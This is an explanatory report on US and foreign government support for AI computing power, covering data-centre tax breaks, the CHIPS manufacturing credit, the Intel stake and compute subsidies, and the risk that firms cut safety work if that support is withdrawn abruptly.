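# Government subsidies for AI computing power and the risk of sudden withdrawal

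## How tax breaks and public money reach an AI data centre

AI firms train models and run them for customers using compute, which is computing power supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres. Private companies pay for most of it, but governments help by giving data centres tax breaks, giving or lending money to firms in the supply chain, buying shares in some of them, and providing electricity or land below the market price. Public support means any government measure that lowers the cost or risk of compute. People disagree about whether some of these measures are subsidies, most sharply over a federal rule on when firms may deduct the cost of equipment.

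Many US states wrote their data-centre tax breaks before the AI boom, when data centres mostly powered websites and streamed video. Ohio's exemption for servers cost the state more than $1.5 billion in 2025, over ten times the original estimate, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times republished. In 2026, governors or legislators in more than ten states cut back such tax breaks, and Congress is considering cuts of its own. A firm that planned around the support and then quickly lost it might cancel projects, rush a model to market to bring in revenue, or spend less on safety work (the testing, monitoring and research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm). How likely this is depends partly on which firms receive the support and how much it is worth to them.

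### Who pays whom

The money starts with users, who pay AI labs (firms that train large models and sell access to them) either by subscription or by how much text the model processes. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that the labs' largest costs are skilled staff and compute. At the start of 2026 several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, owned no large data centres and rented compute from cloud providers. These providers usually charge per chip per hour, but big customers negotiate contracts with a minimum yearly spend.

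The largest cloud providers are hyperscalers, the few companies that build data centres on the largest scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65 percent of the global cloud market. Meta builds on a similar scale, but mostly for its own products. Meta and Google also run their own AI labs. Hyperscalers in turn pay the chip makers. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan produce them, and companies such as Dell assemble them into servers.

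A hyperscaler often leases its data centre from a developer, which acquires the land, arranges the power and constructs the building, usually with borrowed money. The hyperscaler first signs a long lease, which the developer shows to lenders as proof of future income. The rent then repays the loans. The Irish Times, in *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026), likens this to the way developers finance many apartment schemes in Ireland. Meta is using a variant in Louisiana and Texas, where it is providing 20 percent of an expected $41 billion and will start paying rent on the finished sites in 2028 and 2029.

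A good part of the risk falls on lenders the public rarely hears about. The Federal Reserve first looked closely at the financing of AI data centres in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier slices of the developers' debt. Seven large technology firms had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, and given more than $2 trillion in purchase commitments and guarantees. The Fed cautions that these sums are undiscounted, so one cannot simply add them to the firms' debts.

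Hyperscalers and chip makers have invested more than $100 billion in AI labs and young cloud companies, which then spend it on chips and compute from the same investors. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr called this "circular financing" in a speech that Asianet Newsable covered in *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'*. He noted that the sums, though small for the investors, are critical for the firms that receive them.

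The firm that claims a tax break may not be the one that benefits from it. Suppose a developer owns the building and its tenant owns the servers. A property tax reduction on the building goes to the developer and a sales tax exemption on the servers goes to the tenant, but the lease can pass either saving to the other party. The National Law Review advises Texas operators to check the lease clauses that determine whether the landlord or the tenant would bear a new tax.

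### How much the firms are spending

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the forecasts that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta gave investors in October 2026 and got $720 to $740 billion for the year, including about $220 billion from Amazon. The four companies are spending roughly three times what they spent two years ago, according to New York Times figures cited by the International Business Times in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. The credit-rating firm Moody's also counts Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud provider. It expects $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Moody's* (2026).

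Most of these companies now spend more cash than they bring in. The six firms in the Moody's forecast generated $644 billion after dividends in the twelve months to June. Using company filings, PYMNTS found in *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* that five firms spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. A tax break that delivers cash early is therefore probably worth more to the others now than when they had money to spare.

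Most of the spending goes on equipment that wears out or becomes outdated quickly. Google told investors that about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35 percent went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. Taxes on equipment are therefore a heavier burden for a data centre than for most businesses, and relief from them is worth more.

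### Five forms of public support

Public support takes five main forms:

- Tax relief: the government collects less tax from a firm or its investors, through exemptions, reductions, credits or earlier deductions.
- Cash: the government pays part of the cost of a project, as the United States has done with grants for chip factories.
- Credit: the government lends money or guarantees a private loan, so that the borrower pays less interest or can borrow at all.
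- Public ownership: the government buys shares in a firm, as the United States did with the chip maker Intel in 2025, or owns the machines itself, as with public supercomputers.
- Cheap inputs: the government or a regulated utility provides power, land or water for less than other buyers pay.

A tax break can work almost like a cash grant. A company that builds a solar farm or a battery beside its data centre can earn a federal tax credit and sell it to another taxpayer at a discount. The sale can bring in money up to 18 months sooner than a tax return would, according to Ian Boccaccio and Dane Ware, consultants at the tax firm Ryan, in Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* (2026). They also put Virginia's negotiated energy discounts at 10 to 20 percent.

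Tax relief reaches far more US data centres than the other forms of subsidy do, because the federal deduction rule applies nationwide and most states add their own relief.

### State sales tax exemptions

Most US states charge sales tax on goods, which in principle include the servers a company buys. A sales tax exemption lets a data centre buy servers and other equipment without paying this tax. Thirty-seven states offer some version of this exemption.

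In Texas, a company applies to the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, to have its data centre certified. The building must cover at least 100,000 square feet, and the company must invest $200 million over five years and create 20 jobs that pay above the local average. Certification exempts the company from the 6.25 percent state tax on servers, cooling systems, generators, software and electricity for up to 15 years. Projects with $500 million of investment and 40 jobs get 20 years. State auditors check facilities after they are certified. By July 2026 they had reviewed 20 of the 138 certified facilities and found that six did not meet the requirements.

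The tax break is a percentage of what the firm spends, so its cost to the state rises as the industry grows, without any new vote. Texas officials first estimated that it would cost $14.6 million in the 2014–15 budget cycle. They project $3.3 billion for 2028–29.

In *State Taxation of Data Centers*, Walczak (2025) calculates the sales tax that a model data centre would owe without an exemption. The centre costs $1 billion, of which $775 million is equipment. At the average combined state and local rate of 7.52 percent, it would owe $58.3 million in the first year and $9.7 million in each later year, as the owner replaces equipment that wears out at different speeds. Walczak writes for the Tax Foundation, a think tank which holds that sales tax should fall only on final consumers. On that view, an exemption for servers is ordinary tax policy. Some states exempt all business machinery by default.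 Others tax machinery in general but exempt data centres that meet certain targets, which looks much more like special treatment.

### Local property tax abatements

Local governments tax land and buildings, and many also tax the equipment inside. With most sales tax waived, these are the largest taxes a data centre pays. Across the 12 places that Walczak modelled, taxes on real estate and equipment made up about 58 percent of the total tax burden over ten years, compared with 14 percent for sales tax.

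The tax on equipment falls as the equipment ages. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, taxes computers on 50 percent of their purchase price in the first year. The proportion drops by ten percentage points a year until it reaches 10 percent, and then stays there. Walczak's model data centre would pay the county $16.1 million on its equipment in the first year and about $8.5 million a year once it was replacing equipment on a regular cycle.

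An abatement is an agreement to cancel part of a property tax bill for a fixed period. The company usually negotiates it before choosing a site. The assessor values the property as usual, the local government waives the agreed percentage, and the full bill returns when the period ends. Boccaccio and Ware, who advise developers, list available reductions of up to 80 percent in Virginia, up to 75 percent for as long as 20 years in Nevada, and 50 or 75 percent for ten years in Texas. Companies and governments seldom publish the final deals. Some governments lower the tax in other ways. In Walczak's model, North Carolina reimburses 90 percent of it for five years, and other governments accept a smaller negotiated payment instead.

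These agreements are more generous than the percentages make them look because they cut taxes in the first years, when the equipment is new and its taxable value is highest. In Walczak's model, a data centre in Atlanta pays no tax on its equipment at first and later pays about $3.8 million a year.

### Full expensing

Corporate income tax falls on profit, so a company can always deduct what it pays for servers, but the timing depends on the tax rules. Under the ordinary federal rules, a company spreads the deduction for computers over a five-year schedule. Full expensing, which US law calls 100 percent bonus depreciation, lets it deduct the whole cost in the first year. The 2025 tax law made full expensing permanent.

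The federal rule covers servers and most other equipment. It generally does not cover the building, but developers hire specialists to reclassify as much of the construction cost as they can as equipment. Eighteen states follow the rule in their own corporate taxes, and most of the rest keep a depreciation schedule.

A company needs taxable profit to benefit immediately from deducting the cost of new servers. Amazon or Google can set that cost against profits from the whole business. A standalone data centre has little income in its first year and owes no income tax, so it has to carry the unused deduction forward and loses some of the benefit of deducting the cost early.

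### Opportunity Zones

Congress created Opportunity Zones in 2017 to draw private money into poorer areas. The tax break goes to investors, so the firm that runs the data centre gains only if the break helps it raise money more cheaply.

An investor who sells an asset at a profit normally owes tax on the gain. The investor can defer that tax by putting the gain into a special fund within 180 days. The fund must keep at least 90 percent of its assets in zone property. For investments made from January 2027, the deferral lasts up to five years. An investor who stays in for those five years owes no tax on 10 percent of the original gain, or on 30 percent if the fund specialises in rural zones. An investor who stays in for at least ten years also owes no federal tax on the growth of the investment.

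An investor might put a $100 million capital gain into a rural fund that is building a data centre. After five years the investor pays tax on $70 million. If the stake is worth $180 million when sold in year ten, the $80 million increase is free of federal tax. The rural terms could suit data centres, which need a lot of land, and the Wall Street Journal article mentions that these terms could provide relief in future. Hyperscalers that pay for construction out of sales revenue have no capital gain to reinvest, so the programme looks more useful to developers who raise money from outside investors.

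### One billion dollars of servers

Suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion of servers for a certified data centre in Texas. The sales tax exemption is the easy part:

$1 billion × 6.25 percent = $62.5 million

The company saves that amount again each time it replaces the servers. Walczak says companies replace servers every five to six years for ordinary cloud computing and often every three years for AI. Over a 15-year exemption, a company that replaces everything every five years makes three purchases and saves $187.5 million. On a three-year cycle, it makes five purchases and saves $312.5 million. Both totals assume constant prices and don't adjust for later savings being worth less today.

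Full expensing takes more steps, because the company would get the same deductions in the end anyway. What it gains is time. Let z be the present value of the normal deductions for each dollar of equipment, that is, what those future deductions are worth today. A dollar deducted at once is worth a full dollar of deduction, so expensing adds 1 − z. Each dollar of deduction saves tax at the company's tax rate, which gives:

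gain per dollar of equipment = tax rate × (1 − z)

The value of z is the sum of the yearly percentages in the five-year schedule after each is discounted. The schedule covers six tax years because it treats equipment as if the company bought it halfway through the year. This calculation uses a discount rate of 8 percent and assumes the company takes the first deduction immediately.

| When the company deducts | Share of cost | Deduction | Value today |
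|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 20% | $200.0m | $200.0m |
| After 1 year | 32% | $320.0m | $296.3m |
| After 2 years | 19.2% | $192.0m | $164.6m |
| After 3 years | 11.52% | $115.2m | $91.4m |
| After 4 years | 11.52% | $115.2m | $84.7m |
| After 5 years | 5.76% | $57.6m | $39.2m |
| Total | 100% | $1,000.0m | $876.2m |

So z is about 0.876. At the federal tax rate of 21 percent, the gain is 0.21 × (1 − 0.876), or about 2.6 cents per dollar. That is $26 million on $1 billion of servers.

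Expensing works like an interest-free loan from the government. In the first year the company deducts $1 billion instead of the $200 million the schedule would allow, which lowers its tax bill by $168 million. It pays that back through higher taxes over the next five years, because it has no deductions left. The $26 million is the value of having the money in the meantime. For a company whose capital spending exceeds its cash flow, the $168 million may matter more than the $26 million.

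On these numbers, the state exemption is worth more than twice as much as the federal rule, but this somewhat overstates its advantage, because a company that paid sales tax would add it to the cost of the servers and deduct it. With full expensing and a 21 percent tax rate, the $62.5 million in sales tax would cost the company about $49 million. Allowing for this overlap, the two measures together cut the after-tax cost of the servers from about $867 million to $790 million, or by roughly 9 percent.

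The gain from expensing also depends on the discount rate. It is about $17 million at 5 percent and about $36 million at 12 percent, so a developer that borrows at high rates would value early deductions more than a hyperscaler does, if it had the profits to use them. The example leaves out the building, property tax, local sales tax, electricity and state income tax. It also assumes that the buyer keeps the whole saving. When chips are scarce, the chip maker may be able to charge more because its customers pay less tax, and it then receives part of the public money.

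More importantly, the calculation does not estimate whether the firm would have bought the servers without the tax breaks. It assumes the same purchase in both cases, so it measures only what the tax breaks are worth to a firm that buys the servers.

### Dependence, windfall and abrupt reversal

A windfall is support paid for something the firm would have done anyway. The counterfactual share is the share of investment that would not have happened in a given place without the support. If a state gives up $60 million on each of ten data centres, and two of them would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the counterfactual share is 20 percent. The other eight receive a windfall totalling $480 million. The state has given up $600 million to attract two data centres, a cost of $300 million each.

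A firm's dependence on support is the degree to which its investment or deployment would fall if the support ended. The counterfactual share applies to a place instead, and it can be high even when dependence is low. If one state repeals its tax exemption and a hyperscaler moves its next project across the border, the state loses the whole investment, but the hyperscaler's total hardly changes. Evidence that a tax break attracts data centres to a state is therefore weak evidence that the industry depends on tax breaks.

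An abrupt reversal is a withdrawal of support that happens faster than firms can adjust projects already planned or under way. How much notice firms need depends on the project. Two years is ample for a company deciding where to put its next order of servers, but it may be far too short for a developer that borrowed on the assumption that its purchases would be untaxed for 15 years. Governments can soften a repeal by grandfathering, which means letting already approved projects keep the benefit after it ends for new ones.

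A sudden withdrawal of public support would make AI more dangerous only if four conditions were all met. First, firms' total investment, not just its location, must depend on the support. Second, governments must be able to remove it faster than firms can adjust. Third, the loss must be large enough, given firms' existing debts and leases, to force them to cut back sharply rather than grow more slowly. Fourth, firms must respond by releasing models too early or by leaving safety work without the money, compute or access it needs to be useful.

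Supporters of public money for compute say that the expansion needs it. Some critics call it a windfall for firms that would expand anyway, and others say that it makes the expansion fragile. Supporters and this second group of critics want opposite policies, but both assume that the expansion depends a good deal on public money. If the largest firms would expand without it, a sudden withdrawal would endanger only the smaller firms that rely on borrowed money.

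## The case that governments must pay for chips and computing power

Supporters of public money for compute worry that private firms left to themselves will build too little of the supply chain, build it in risky places, and sell compute only to customers who can pay. They rarely argue that Microsoft or Google is short of cash. They give four reasons for governments to step in: innovators collect only a small part of what their work is worth, a few foreign suppliers could cut off the supply of AI chips, rival governments already pay, and most researchers and small firms can't afford the compute they need. These reasons justify different kinds of spending, and they support subsidies for factories and public machines better than subsidies for private data centres.

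### Benefits that innovators cannot charge for

A spillover is a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for it. When a lab finds a cheaper way to train models, rivals copy it and customers build products on it, mostly without paying the lab. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that US innovators had captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948.

Suppose a research project would cost a firm $100 million and be worth $300 million to society, but the firm could collect only $80 million of that. The firm would turn the project down. A subsidy of a little over $20 million would change its decision, and society would come out $200 million ahead. If the firm could collect $120 million, it would do the project anyway, and the same subsidy would be a windfall. Large spillovers therefore justify a subsidy only when the firm would not do the project without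 it.

This argument fits research better than data centres, whose owners charge for every hour of use. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told a House hearing in April that public money should go to things neither a single company nor the whole industry would do alone (Broadband Breakfast, *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race*, 2026).

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to GDP growth over three years, citing an internal analysis. This estimate covers the total gain, some of which would presumably be the construction spending itself. The case for a subsidy depends on the part of the gain that firms can't collect, which Lehane does not estimate.

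### Suppliers that could cut off the chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is. The index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a single supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. US competition agencies treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

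| Layer | Index |
|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit | 8,100 |
| Production of gallium, a metal used in some chips | about 9,800 |
| Leading-edge lithography, which prints the circuits | 10,000 |

The packaging score comes almost entirely from one firm with close to 90 percent of the market (90² = 8,100).

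Akimitsu argues that losing supply in these layers is a much greater danger than higher prices. If a mineral makes up 0.1 percent of a server's cost and its price rises tenfold, the server costs 0.9 percent more. But if the supply stops and nothing can replace the mineral, the factory can't make the server. A firm buying at today's price has little reason to pay for a second source that it may never need, so paying for one is a plausible job for governments. Competition law offers little help, because the dominant suppliers are abroad or state-owned. Refining is more concentrated than known mineral reserves are, so other countries could build refineries of their own.

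On these numbers, the case for subsidies is strongest in packaging, memory and refining. It is much weaker for data centres, since cloud computing is one of the least concentrated layers. New US chip factories also leave part of the problem unsolved, because they buy lithography machines from the same single company as everyone else.

A separate security argument concerns the government's own compute. In a letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026) called for "strategic compute", a supply of chips, data centres and operators that the government would secure before it needed them. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, though he accepts that there are differences. Unlike oil, which keeps for decades, AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a compute reserve would need regular new money. It would probably be easier to defend than a general subsidy, since the public would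 get machines it could use.

### What rival governments pay

A chip factory costs at least 30 percent more to build in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and as much as 50 percent more than in China, according to Tech Times' *Chip Industry Presses Congress to Extend the Tax Credit* (2026). The US share of world chip manufacturing fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2022.

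Other governments also offer incentives. According to Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*, the industry association SEMI told Congress that South Korea and Taiwan give tax credits for research, South Korea also supports investment in the chip supply chain, and Japan combines grants with a 20 percent cut in corporate income tax. The Semiconductor Industry Association and 17 other trade groups write in their *AMIC Multiassociation Letter* (2026) that the United States is one of the few major chip-making regions without a special tax incentive for chip design.

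The main US answer is the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which gives a firm back 35 percent of what it invests in a factory that makes chips or chip-making equipment. A factory that would cost $10 billion in Taiwan costs $13 billion in the United States at a 30 percent premium, and the credit reduces that to $8.45 billion. A factory that costs $10 billion in China could cost up to $15 billion in the United States, or $9.75 billion after the credit. The credit's original rate of 25 percent would have reduced that $15 billion only to $11.25 billion, so the increase to 35 percent closed the gap with China. These figures exclude running costs and assume that all the spending qualifies.

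If every government matches the others' subsidies, the factories may end up roughly where they would have been anyway, with taxpayers everywhere poorer. Supporters can reply that the first country to stop paying loses the factories, and that the security argument calls for spare capacity in several countries.

### The chip credit and its deadline

Congress created the credit in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The 2025 tax law raised the rate to 35 percent for property that enters service after 2025, but kept the original deadline. A firm can claim the credit only if construction begins by December 31, 2026.

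Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near* describes two ways a firm can meet the deadline. It can begin significant physical work, such as pouring a foundation, or it can pay or commit at least 5 percent of the total cost. Planning, permits and site clearing don't count. For a $10 billion factory, 5 percent is $500 million, though the firm would need more if the final cost rose. The firm must then keep working on the project. Treasury rules give it up to ten years to finish, so a factory started this December could still earn the credit in 2036. The deadline therefore mostly affects firms that have not yet committed to a project.

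The credit has supporters in both parties. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee promised in August to work for an extension, citing jobs, supply chains and national security (Senate Finance Committee, *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*). An extension may still be delayed. Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) notes that Congress often lets tax breaks expire and then renews them retroactively, and that Democrats may prefer to wait until they control both chambers in January. The next opportunity for an extension is the government funding bill, due by December 11.

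Official scorekeepers first expected the credit to cost $24.3 billion from 2022 to 2031. Their later figures imply more than $70 billion under current law, according to the Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*. Cato, a libertarian think tank that wants the credit to expire, estimates that a permanent version would cost $125 billion to $325 billion over ten years. The range is wide partly because the credit has no cap, so its cost depends on how much firms build.

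### Grants, and a stake in Intel

The CHIPS Act also gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for grants and loans, which firms applied for project by project. The tax credit has been worth more to most recipients. Intel recorded $5.4 billion in credits in 2025 and $769 million in CHIPS grants.

The Biden administration had awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion in grants, with payments tied to milestones such as finishing construction or reaching production targets. In August 2025 the Trump administration instead provided funding in exchange for shares, on terms described in Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. Intel received $5.7 billion at closing and issued about 275 million shares. It set aside another 159 million for release as it earns up to $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme that supports chip-making for the US government. The 9.9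 percent government stake that Intel announced includes all the shares set aside, so the government received less than two-thirds of it at closing. The Commerce Department also received a warrant, a conditional right to buy about 241 million more shares at $20 each.

The government and Intel dropped the project milestones for the $5.7 billion. Taxpayers now gain if Intel's share price rises, which they would not have under a grant. But the government gave up its main way to withhold money if Intel failed to build the US factories it was being paid to build. An Intel shareholder is suing over the deal, alleging that officials pressed the board to accept it.

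### Compute for people who can't afford it

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites an estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. Few universities or small companies can afford anything close to that. In another submission to the White House, OpenAI warned that a shortage of compute would hold back universities, national laboratories and startups, and that countries that build faster would make the breakthroughs instead.

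Several Chinese cities pay part of companies' computing costs, often through vouchers. In 2024 Beijing's city government was offering 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) to firms that provide large-model services, and covered up to 30 percent of their computing costs. Shenzhen was offering 500 million yuan and covered up to 50 percent. If every firm claimed the maximum rate, the two budgets together would support about 1.3 billion yuan of compute, less than a thousandth of what the four biggest US builders plan to spend in 2026. Subsidies of this size can help a startup but can't drive a national expansion. China's central government puts far more into manufacturing through its national chip fund, which buys shares in chip companies and began its third phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion).

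The European Union relies more on publicly funded supercomputers, which its AI Factories make available to startups and researchers along with technical help. In April 2025 the European Commission also set out plans for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and aimed to raise €20 billion of public and private money for them. India uses privately owned chips. Under a programme it approved in March 2024, the government pays up to 40 percent of the compute costs of eligible startups, researchers and students. By late 2025 the programme offered about 38,000 chips at around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

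These programmes have perhaps the clearest justification of any form of support, because they are aimed at users who would otherwise lack computing power, including some safety researchers. They are also small and depend on yearly budgets. Britain cancelled a planned supercomputer in 2024 after a change of government.

### What OpenAI asked for

In OpenAI's October 2025 letter, Lehane asked the White House to work with Congress to extend the chip credit to the chip supply chain, AI servers, AI data centres, and grid equipment such as transformers and the special steel inside them. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, which set off a separate argument about bailouts. His main reason was rivalry with China, which added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. Business Day's *OpenAI's Altman pushes US for wider Chips Act credit*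 (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly defended the request and said it would help the whole industry.

Lehane wrote that a wider credit would "lower the effective cost of capital, de-risk early investment, and unlock private capital". The first of these claims is easy to check. Ignoring other taxes, a piece of equipment is worth buying if it earns enough each year to pay investors and make up for wear:

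yearly earnings needed = what the firm pays × (required return + yearly loss of value)

If investors require a return of 10 percent a year and servers lose 20 percent of their value a year, servers that cost $1 billion must earn $300 million in the first year. With a 35 percent credit, the firm pays $650 million and the servers need to earn only $195 million. Without the credit, servers that earned $195 million would be worth buying only if investors accepted a return slightly below zero. For a building that loses 2.5 percent of its value a year, the same credit is like cutting the required return from 10 percent to about 5.6 percent. A credit on the purchase price therefore has the most effect on equipment that wears out quickly, which accounts for most of the spending on AI data centres.

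The claim is right as arithmetic, but we can't infer from it whether the data centres needed the help. The credit would be worth $350 million on $1 billion of servers, about four times the combined value of the Texas sales tax exemption and full expensing in the earlier example. OpenAI planned to invest more than $400 billion in its Stargate data centres over three years. If all of that qualified, the credit would come to at least $140 billion.

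A firm that owes little tax can take the chip credit in cash, so the credit would help a loss-making developer in a way that early deductions can't. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to a Senate Banking Committee letter (2025) in which Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the company of trying to use a credit for chip factories to pay for risky commercial data centres. The tax scholar Andrew Leahey did not rule out support, but in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025) he proposed that recipients disclose their state and local tax deals, report their energy use, and return money if the promised jobs don't appear. Congress has shown more interest in smaller changes, such as the two bipartisan bills that Leddy describes, which would cover chip-making materials and chip factories in space.

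### Support for using AI

A credit for a chip factory takes years to benefit AI users, because the factory must first open and sell its chips. A subsidy for using computing power works much sooner because the machines already exist. If the government pays half of a small firm's computing bill, the firm can adapt a model to more of its own data, answer more queries, or charge its customers less.

Public machines can also affect how quickly a government can use new models. Los Alamos National Laboratory already had the Venado supercomputer when OpenAI's o3 model became available, so its researchers could run the model securely on site. Lehane calls this an exception and points out that models improve within months, while new computing power takes much longer to install.

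The same difference in speed applies when support ends. A firm that loses a credit for a future factory can still run everything it has, but a startup that loses half of its compute budget may have to shrink its service within weeks. The total amount of compute would hardly change, but fewer people would be able to use it.

### When a compute subsidy is worth its cost

Qian and colleagues built a formal model of one AI developer that sells to two competing firms, such as two makers of legal software. Each firm supplies data, and the developer uses it to fine-tune its model, which means training it further on the firm's specialised material. Four assumptions do most of the work:

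- Quality rises with data: a firm that supplies V units gets a product of quality α + V, where α is the quality of the original model.
- Costs rise with the square of the data: the developer spends c_F × V² on computing, and the firm spends c_V × V² on preparing the data.
- Consumers buy more from a firm when its price falls or its quality rises, both on its own and relative to its rival.
- The developer first sets its prices for fine-tuning and for use. The firms then choose how much data to supply, and after that the prices of their products.

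The government pays a fraction x of the developer's computing cost. The developer then charges less for fine-tuning, the firms supply more data, and the products improve. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, always rises. But Qian and colleagues call the subsidy cost-effective only if consumers gain more than the government spends. They prove that this can happen only when c_F + 2c_V is below a threshold.

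A simple case shows why. Assume that the two firms don't compete with each other and that α is zero. Let K = c_F(1 − x) + 2c_V, the cost that remains after the subsidy. Provided that K is above ½, solving the model gives for each firm:

data supplied = 1 / (4K − 2)

quantity sold = K / (4K − 2)

consumer surplus = ½ × (quantity sold)²

The threshold in this case is exactly 1. The table compares a low-cost market (c_F = 0.2 and c_V = 0.3, so the sum is 0.8) with a high-cost one (c_F = 0.6 and c_V = 0.5, so the sum is 1.6). Amounts are per firm, in thousandths of the model's units.

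| Share of computing cost the government pays | Low cost: consumers gain | Low cost: government spends | High cost: consumers gain | High cost: government spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59 | 50 | 7 | 10 |
| 50% | 161 | 156 | 16 | 29 |
| 75% | 365 | 417 | 32 | 67 |

In the high-cost market, the firms add little data even with help, so the subsidy loses money at every rate. In the low-cost market, a modest subsidy pays off, but a generous one doesn't, because it encourages the firms to fine-tune far more than consumers value. In the model, subsidies therefore become easier to justify as compute gets cheaper, which runs counter to the usual argument that governments should step in because compute is expensive.

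The test is harsh because it ignores the firms' profits and leaves out spillovers and security, which are most of the reason for paying. A supporter could accept the result and still want the subsidy. Qian and colleagues also don't estimate the costs from real data, so their work doesn't show which side of the threshold Beijing or Shenzhen is on.

### Who keeps a usage subsidy

A subsidy for users may end up with the company that sells to them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, examine a government that pays an application maker a fixed amount for each unit of AI it buys. In response, the developer of the AI model can switch between a low and a high fee. It can also change how open the model is, meaning how much information and how many tools it publishes to help customers adapt it.

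The model has two periods, and a rival developer arrives in the second. Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, which increases its use, but it also makes it easier for the customer to move to the rival. Experience works the other way, because a customer that has used the first model a lot can adapt it more cheaply next time. When the rival arrives, the customer stays if

k × use in the first period ≥ openness in the first period

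where k measures how much experience helps. When k is large, the developer charges the low fee at first, so that the customer builds up experience and stays.

A subsidy can upset this strategy. It increases the amount the customer buys, which makes the high fee more tempting. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5. Solving that example with k = 0.185 gives:

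| | Without subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee, first period | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| What the customer pays after the subsidy, first period | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Openness, first period | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Use, first period | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Use, second period | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Developer's profit, both periods | 9.6 | 11.7 |

Although the government subsidizes AI to make it cheaper, the customer pays more than twice as much per unit in the first period and uses less AI in both periods.

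In the example, this outcome occurs only when k is between about 0.180 and 0.187, out of a permitted range from zero to about 0.26. At other values the developer leaves its fee alone and the customer keeps the whole subsidy. The model allows only two fees, but an actual developer could raise its price by a few percent and keep part of the subsidy, so real markets are unlikely to be so all-or-nothing. Xu and colleagues conclude that a government judging such a subsidy should also consider how developers are likely to change their prices and openness. A public supercomputer avoids some of the problem, because the government sets the price of using it.

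### Can governments choose well?

Critics of industrial policy often object that officials can't tell which firms will succeed. This objection applies more to grants and share purchases than to the chip credit, which any company with a qualifying factory can claim. Even so, most of the disclosed money goes to a few firms. Intel accounts for $9.9 billion of the $14.7 billion in credits that the Cato Institute found in company filings, although the filings leave out or obscure large recipients such as Samsung, Micron and TSMC.

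The trade groups' *AMIC Multiassociation Letter* attributes more than $640 billion of investment in 140 projects to the policy, though according to a footnote, some of these investments don't qualify for the credit. Timing is a bigger problem. In an analysis cited by the Cato Institute, Jack Salmon looked at the CHIPS Act grants he could match to projects. He found that 65 percent of the money went to projects that firms had announced before the law passed, including 27 percent to projects announced before the bill existed. The remaining 38 percent is harder to interpret, because some of those firms may have expected a subsidy. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020, two years before the law, and the factory now makes wafers for Nvidia's AI processors. The factory is clearly a success, but how much the subsidy contributed is uncertain.

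Older programmes have had longer to show results. Nathan Lane's *Manufacturing Revolutions* examines South Korea's support for heavy industry and chemicals from 1973 to 1979. The favoured industries grew faster, as did industries that bought from them, and the gains lasted after the programme ended abruptly with the president's assassination. This is probably the best evidence that temporary support can build something that survives its withdrawal. The evidence on chips is more mixed. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, by Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), finds that government support was vital to the industry's growth, but that chip makers learn less from experience than many people assume and that much of what they learn spreads to other countries. These findings support the case for some government to subsidise chips, but weaken the case for any particular country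 to do so.

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur found that China's support for shipbuilding after 2006 greatly increased the country's share of the world market, but also drew in inefficient firms and left shipyards idle. They concluded that China would have wasted less by favouring productive firms, and by spending more in slumps and less in booms. The chip credit is paying out in a boom, with world chip sales reaching $298.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 25 percent more than in the previous quarter.

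## The case that AI firms would build without the money

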